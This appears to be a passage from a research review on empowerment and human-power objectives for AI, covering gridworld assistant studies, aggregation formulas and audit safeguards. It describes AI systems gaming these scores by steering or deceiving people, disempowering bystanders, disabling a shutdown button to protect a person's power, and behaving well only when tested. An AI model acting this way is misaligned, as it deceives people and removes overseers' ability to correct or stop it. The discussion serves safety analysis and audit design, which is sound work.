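Irrelevant options raise empowerment, as they did for the robot that blocked the rooms and left the switches working. Individual power avoids that problem if the list of goals is sensible, but padding the list with goals that come true anyway can hide a lack of influence. With ζ = 2, adding six goals such as "the bank opens tomorrow" would raise the score of the employee with the inert button from −1 bit to 2.7 bits and that of the employee at the working gate from 1 bit to 3 bits. The gap between them would shrink from 2 bits to 0.3.

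*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* warns that a similar problem can arise without deliberate cheating. Training could produce "convenient" but inaccurate world models and goal lists, leading to wishful thinking, especially about how people behave. For example, an AI that assumes people never make mistakes will have little reason to help them avoid mistakes.

Steering people leaves most of the scores unchanged, so an AI that maximises the scores has no reason to avoid it. If the score is how often people get what they want, the AI has a reason to steer them, because persuading someone to want what is about to happen is often easier than giving her a choice.

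An AI could also raise people's measured power by deceiving them about each other. Suppose each fisherman in a group will limit his catch only if he believes the others are limiting theirs. An AI could falsely tell each of them that the others have already cut back, which could save the fish stock and leave them all better able to reach their goals. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their objective might encourage this kind of deception, but they say it is unclear whether such effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they raise aggregate human power as their formula measures it. This reasoning is circular because it uses the measure to judge whether the measure has left something out.

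### Helping one person at another's expense

Most of these scores describe one person, so an AI can also raise them by taking power from somebody else. For example, an assistant that reserves every good meeting room for a manager leaves her colleagues without one. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* studies this effect with a simulated user, bystander and assistant on a 5-by-5 grid, where walls and boxes block the way. The user and the bystander each head for a goal square, earn a point for reaching it, and then get a new goal. The assistant's training does not take into account how well the bystander does.

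The researchers trained one type of assistant to maximise the user's effective empowerment over the next three steps, and another to infer the user's goal and help her reach it. They added up the bystander's effective empowerment over the episode, giving later steps slightly less weight, and subtracted this from the bystander's total with an assistant that acted at random. If the result was positive, the trained assistant had disempowered the bystander. The table shows how often this happened in 100 randomly generated layouts for each type of assistant.

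| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The 96% rate is clear evidence of harm. The other rates are harder to interpret, because even an assistant with no systematic effect on the bystander would leave her slightly worse off than the random one in about half of the layouts. At rates of 27% and 31%, she did at least as well as with the random assistant in about 70% of cases. The paper doesn't report the average loss, so a layout where she lost almost nothing counts as much as one where she could hardly move.

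The recorded episodes show how the worst losses happened. An assistant that could only push boxes moved them towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. An assistant that could also pull boxes built a narrow passage and stayed in it. In another layout, the bystander began in a corner behind a box, and the assistant never moved the box because the user would never have a goal there. Assistants that could freeze the bystander did so whenever she tried to move near the user.

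The paper suggests that the goal-inferring assistant treated her movements as noise that made the user's goal harder to work out. The other assistant had less reason to freeze her because its calculation of the user's empowerment already assumed she would move at random. If this explanation is right, the 27% rate is low partly because a simplifying assumption happened to help, and a more realistic model of the bystander might raise it.

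The estimates of empowerment also miss part of what the assistant does. The definition assumes that everyone follows their actual policy, but the estimation algorithm lets the bystander choose one move and then has everyone, including the assistant, move at random. An assistant that would freeze the bystander as soon as she approached the user therefore doesn't lower her score until it has frozen her.

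The paper also proves a condition under which the bystander must lose overall. Suppose the assistant makes η more choices that help the user at the bystander's expense than the random assistant would, with later choices counting for less. If she loses at least δ bits from each and gains at most ε bits from everything else, she loses overall whenever ηδ > ε. For example, if η is 10 and she loses 0.2 bits each time, her total loss of 2 bits outweighs a gain of 1 bit. This is little more than arithmetic, and it can't be used to predict how often an assistant will make such choices.

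The researchers tried to remedy this by having the assistant maximise the sum of the two people's empowerment. They tested it in 110 other layouts, where people had to collect a key before entering their goal. An assistant that served only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of these. In those 106, the joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment 52% of the time and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander also earned more points, but the user earned significantly fewer. Weighting two people equally was a simple choice, but with many bystanders, somebody would have to decide whose power matters most, and the assistant would need to know what each of them can do.

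### Adding up everyone's power

A sum also allows a large gain for the user to outweigh the bystander's loss of everything she had. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* proposes a different way to combine people's individual power:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ I)

The sum runs over all the people, I is each person's individual power, and ξ (xi) is a positive number that sets how much extra weight the formula gives to people with little power. With ξ = 1, a user and a bystander with 1 bit each give P = 0. If an assistant takes the bystander's bit and gives it to the user, their total is still 2 bits, but P falls to −0.32. P would stay below 0 even if the user had a thousand bits.

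Heitzig and Potham prove a more general limit on such trades. If one person loses her only bit, no gain to up to 2^ξ − 1 others who also started with 1 bit can make up for it. With ξ = 3, she is safe from trades that benefit up to seven others. With eight others, the trade raises P once each has more than 2 bits. The protection depends on how many people stand to gain, so a system that serves millions needs a much higher ξ than one that serves an office.

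A high ξ protects the person with the least power but can sacrifice large gains for everyone else. Protecting one person against the combined gains of 8 billion others takes a ξ of about 33. At that setting, if everyone else has 1 bit, raising one person from 0 to 0.2 bits counts for more than giving all the others unlimited power. An AI might then put nearly all its effort into a tiny improvement for somebody it can barely help. Heitzig and Potham accept that their aversion to inequality may seem extreme, but defend it on the grounds that individuals have minimal rights. Those rights seem worth having, but a fixed minimum for each person would express them more directly than a formula in which enough people's gains can outweigh one person's loss.

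The formula also gives the most weight to the AI's estimates for the least powerful people, who may be the people it knows least about. Worse, leaving someone out always raises P, because every person adds a positive term to the sum and P falls as the sum grows. If one person has 1 bit and another has none, P is −0.58 with ξ = 1, but it rises to 1 if the AI stops counting the second person. The formula works for a fixed population, so somebody has to decide how to treat people who die or have not yet been born. Heitzig and Potham expect problems with population ethics, and with deciding who counts as human, when AI systems apply the formula on a very large scale.

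### The case for empowerment as an objective

In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Cannell (2022) argues that a safe AI doesn't need a detailed model of human values because it can empower people instead. The argument relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different long-term goals will seek many of the same things along the way, such as health, wealth and knowledge. An AI that increases someone's power now would therefore serve her long-term values, whatever they are. This approach would also avoid building today's values into a system that may outlast them.

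Cannell adds that nearly every technical objection to an AI that empowers people applies equally to one that empowers itself, so if the first can't work, the second probably can't either. This seems too optimistic. An AI that seeks power for itself can try something and see whether it worked, but one that seeks power for people depends on a model of what they could do, and errors in that model need not cause the AI any problems.

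Several commenters on the post think that such an AI would want people to accumulate resources and never spend them. Cannell agrees that a long horizon favours saving, and suggests giving less weight to power in the distant future or using learned human values for short-term decisions, which explains the "almost" in the title. One critic replies that the cut-off is hard to choose, because the AI becomes short-sighted if it's too short and never lets anyone spend if it's too long.

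The critic and Cannell also disagree about the hovering copilot. The critic thinks it shows that empowerment is not a safe target. Cannell blames the game's short horizon and argues that if the craft had limited fuel and the pilot had years to live after landing, a safe landing would give her the most power. That explains the copilot's behaviour fairly well, but people also give up options for reasons that have nothing to do with the horizon. The commenters mention tourists in a deep-sea submarine, protesters who have themselves tied to a tree, and someone who decides after 500 years that she no longer wants to live. Cannell concedes that an AI working solely for her empowerment would never want her to give up.

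An AI could also raise a person's empowerment by changing what she wants. Suppose it spends Monday making her more power-hungry, and from Tuesday onwards she is better at acquiring resources. Her empowerment rises, much as it would if the AI had spent Monday earning money for her. Cannell replies that a very capable AI would find it more effective to create the wealth itself than to brainwash her. This gives the AI a reason to prefer creating wealth only while that is more effective, and nothing stops it from doing both.

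Channel capacity in particular faces a further criticism, which is that an AI could raise it by encrypting everything a person types and using the result to decide the fate of the universe. Her typing would have vast effects, but she couldn't tell which input would lead to which outcome. Convergence is an argument for increasing people's ability to reach goals they might have, so it supports individual power better than it supports channel capacity.

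Maximising individual power could also lead an AI to resist shutdown. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* analyses a simple model in which an AI helps someone who may press a pause button or a destroy button. Under most settings of the model, the AI disables the destroy button because its destruction would permanently end its help. It leaves the pause button working unless it expects the person to press either button too often, or she has come to depend on it too much. The bank manager could still stop the indispensable lending system, but this AI would take that decision away from the person in order to protect her power.

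Heitzig and Potham suggest making the AI assume a small chance that it will one day start acting at random or even working against human power. It would then have a reason to keep people from depending on it. This could help, but designers would have to choose the probability, and if they set it too low, the destroy button would stay disabled.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who include Heitzig, are more cautious and do not claim that empowerment, goal revelation or individual power is a safe objective by itself. They also announce a companion paper on how an AI that maximises people's capability to reach goals could game the choice of those goals, and how changing the system's architecture would fix this.

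### Safeguards

The most basic safeguard is to keep the world model, the human model and the list of goals out of the AI's control. Another team could train the models only to predict accurately. The AI could not then raise a score by assuming that people are more skilful than they are, but it could still change the people. If staff stop learning to process applications because a model predicts that they will always have help, that may make the prediction true. The human model also goes out of date as people come to rely on the system, so the team has to keep testing it against what reviewers achieve.

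Auditors can also combine measures whose weak points differ:

| Way to raise a score | Scores it can raise | Check that could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Send people only minor decisions | Average causal effect | Trace who decided a random sample of all cases |
| Ask for routine signatures | Degree of responsibility, Shapley value | Plant bad proposals and count the refusals |
| Give worse advice | ResQu score | Compare the quality of decisions with and without the AI |
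| Add irrelevant options | Empowerment | Assign goals that matter and count the successes |
| List easy goals or assume skilful people | Individual power | Compare success rates with chance, one goal at a time |
| Steer what people want | Rate at which people get what they want | Change the AI's aim at random |
| Take power from bystanders | Any score for one person | Measure the bystanders too |

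The auditor should set a minimum for each measure instead of averaging them. Empowerment has no upper limit, so in an average, an AI could make up for failing every other measure by giving people enough irrelevant options. Adding measures that share a weakness doesn't help, because an AI that steers people can pass tests of causal effect, responsibility and potential empowerment all together.

Unpredictable checks make selective cheating risky. If a system ignores the reviewer's choice on 1% of loans, an auditor who tests 300 loans at random has a 95% chance of catching it at least once. This assumes the AI can't tell a test from a real case. If it can, it only has to behave well during the tests, and a larger sample won't help. The checks therefore have to run on real loan files in the system the bank normally uses. The bank can hold back each result until the auditor has recorded it and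 restored the reviewer's real decision.

For a system that pursues a measure of human power, Heitzig and Potham propose soft maximisation to guard against errors in the measure. The AI chooses each action with a probability proportional to 2^(βQ), where Q is the action's expected score in bits and β sets how strongly the AI favours high scores. With β = 1, it is twice as likely to choose an action that scores 1 bit higher. This gives some protection when scores are close, but little against actions that exploit a large error in the measure. If an error made one of two actions score 5 bits higher than the other, an AI with β = 1 would choose it about 97% of the time.

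Heitzig and Potham also mention using the score as a constraint, so that an AI with some other task must not let people's long-term power fall below its starting level. This seems safer than maximisation because the AI gains nothing by raising the score above that level. The AI could still fake the required score if people's real control got in the way of its task. Heitzig and Potham also point out that sometimes no available action may satisfy the constraint.

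Keeping the scores out of training, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues advise for their satisfaction floor, removes the most direct incentive to fake them. But developers can undo this protection by retraining a system each time it fails an audit, even if they never use the score as a reward. If a version that gives people no real control has a 5% chance of passing by luck, there is about a 64% chance that at least one of 20 such versions will pass. An auditor should keep the test cases secret, use new ones for every attempt, and publish the number of failed attempts along with the final score.
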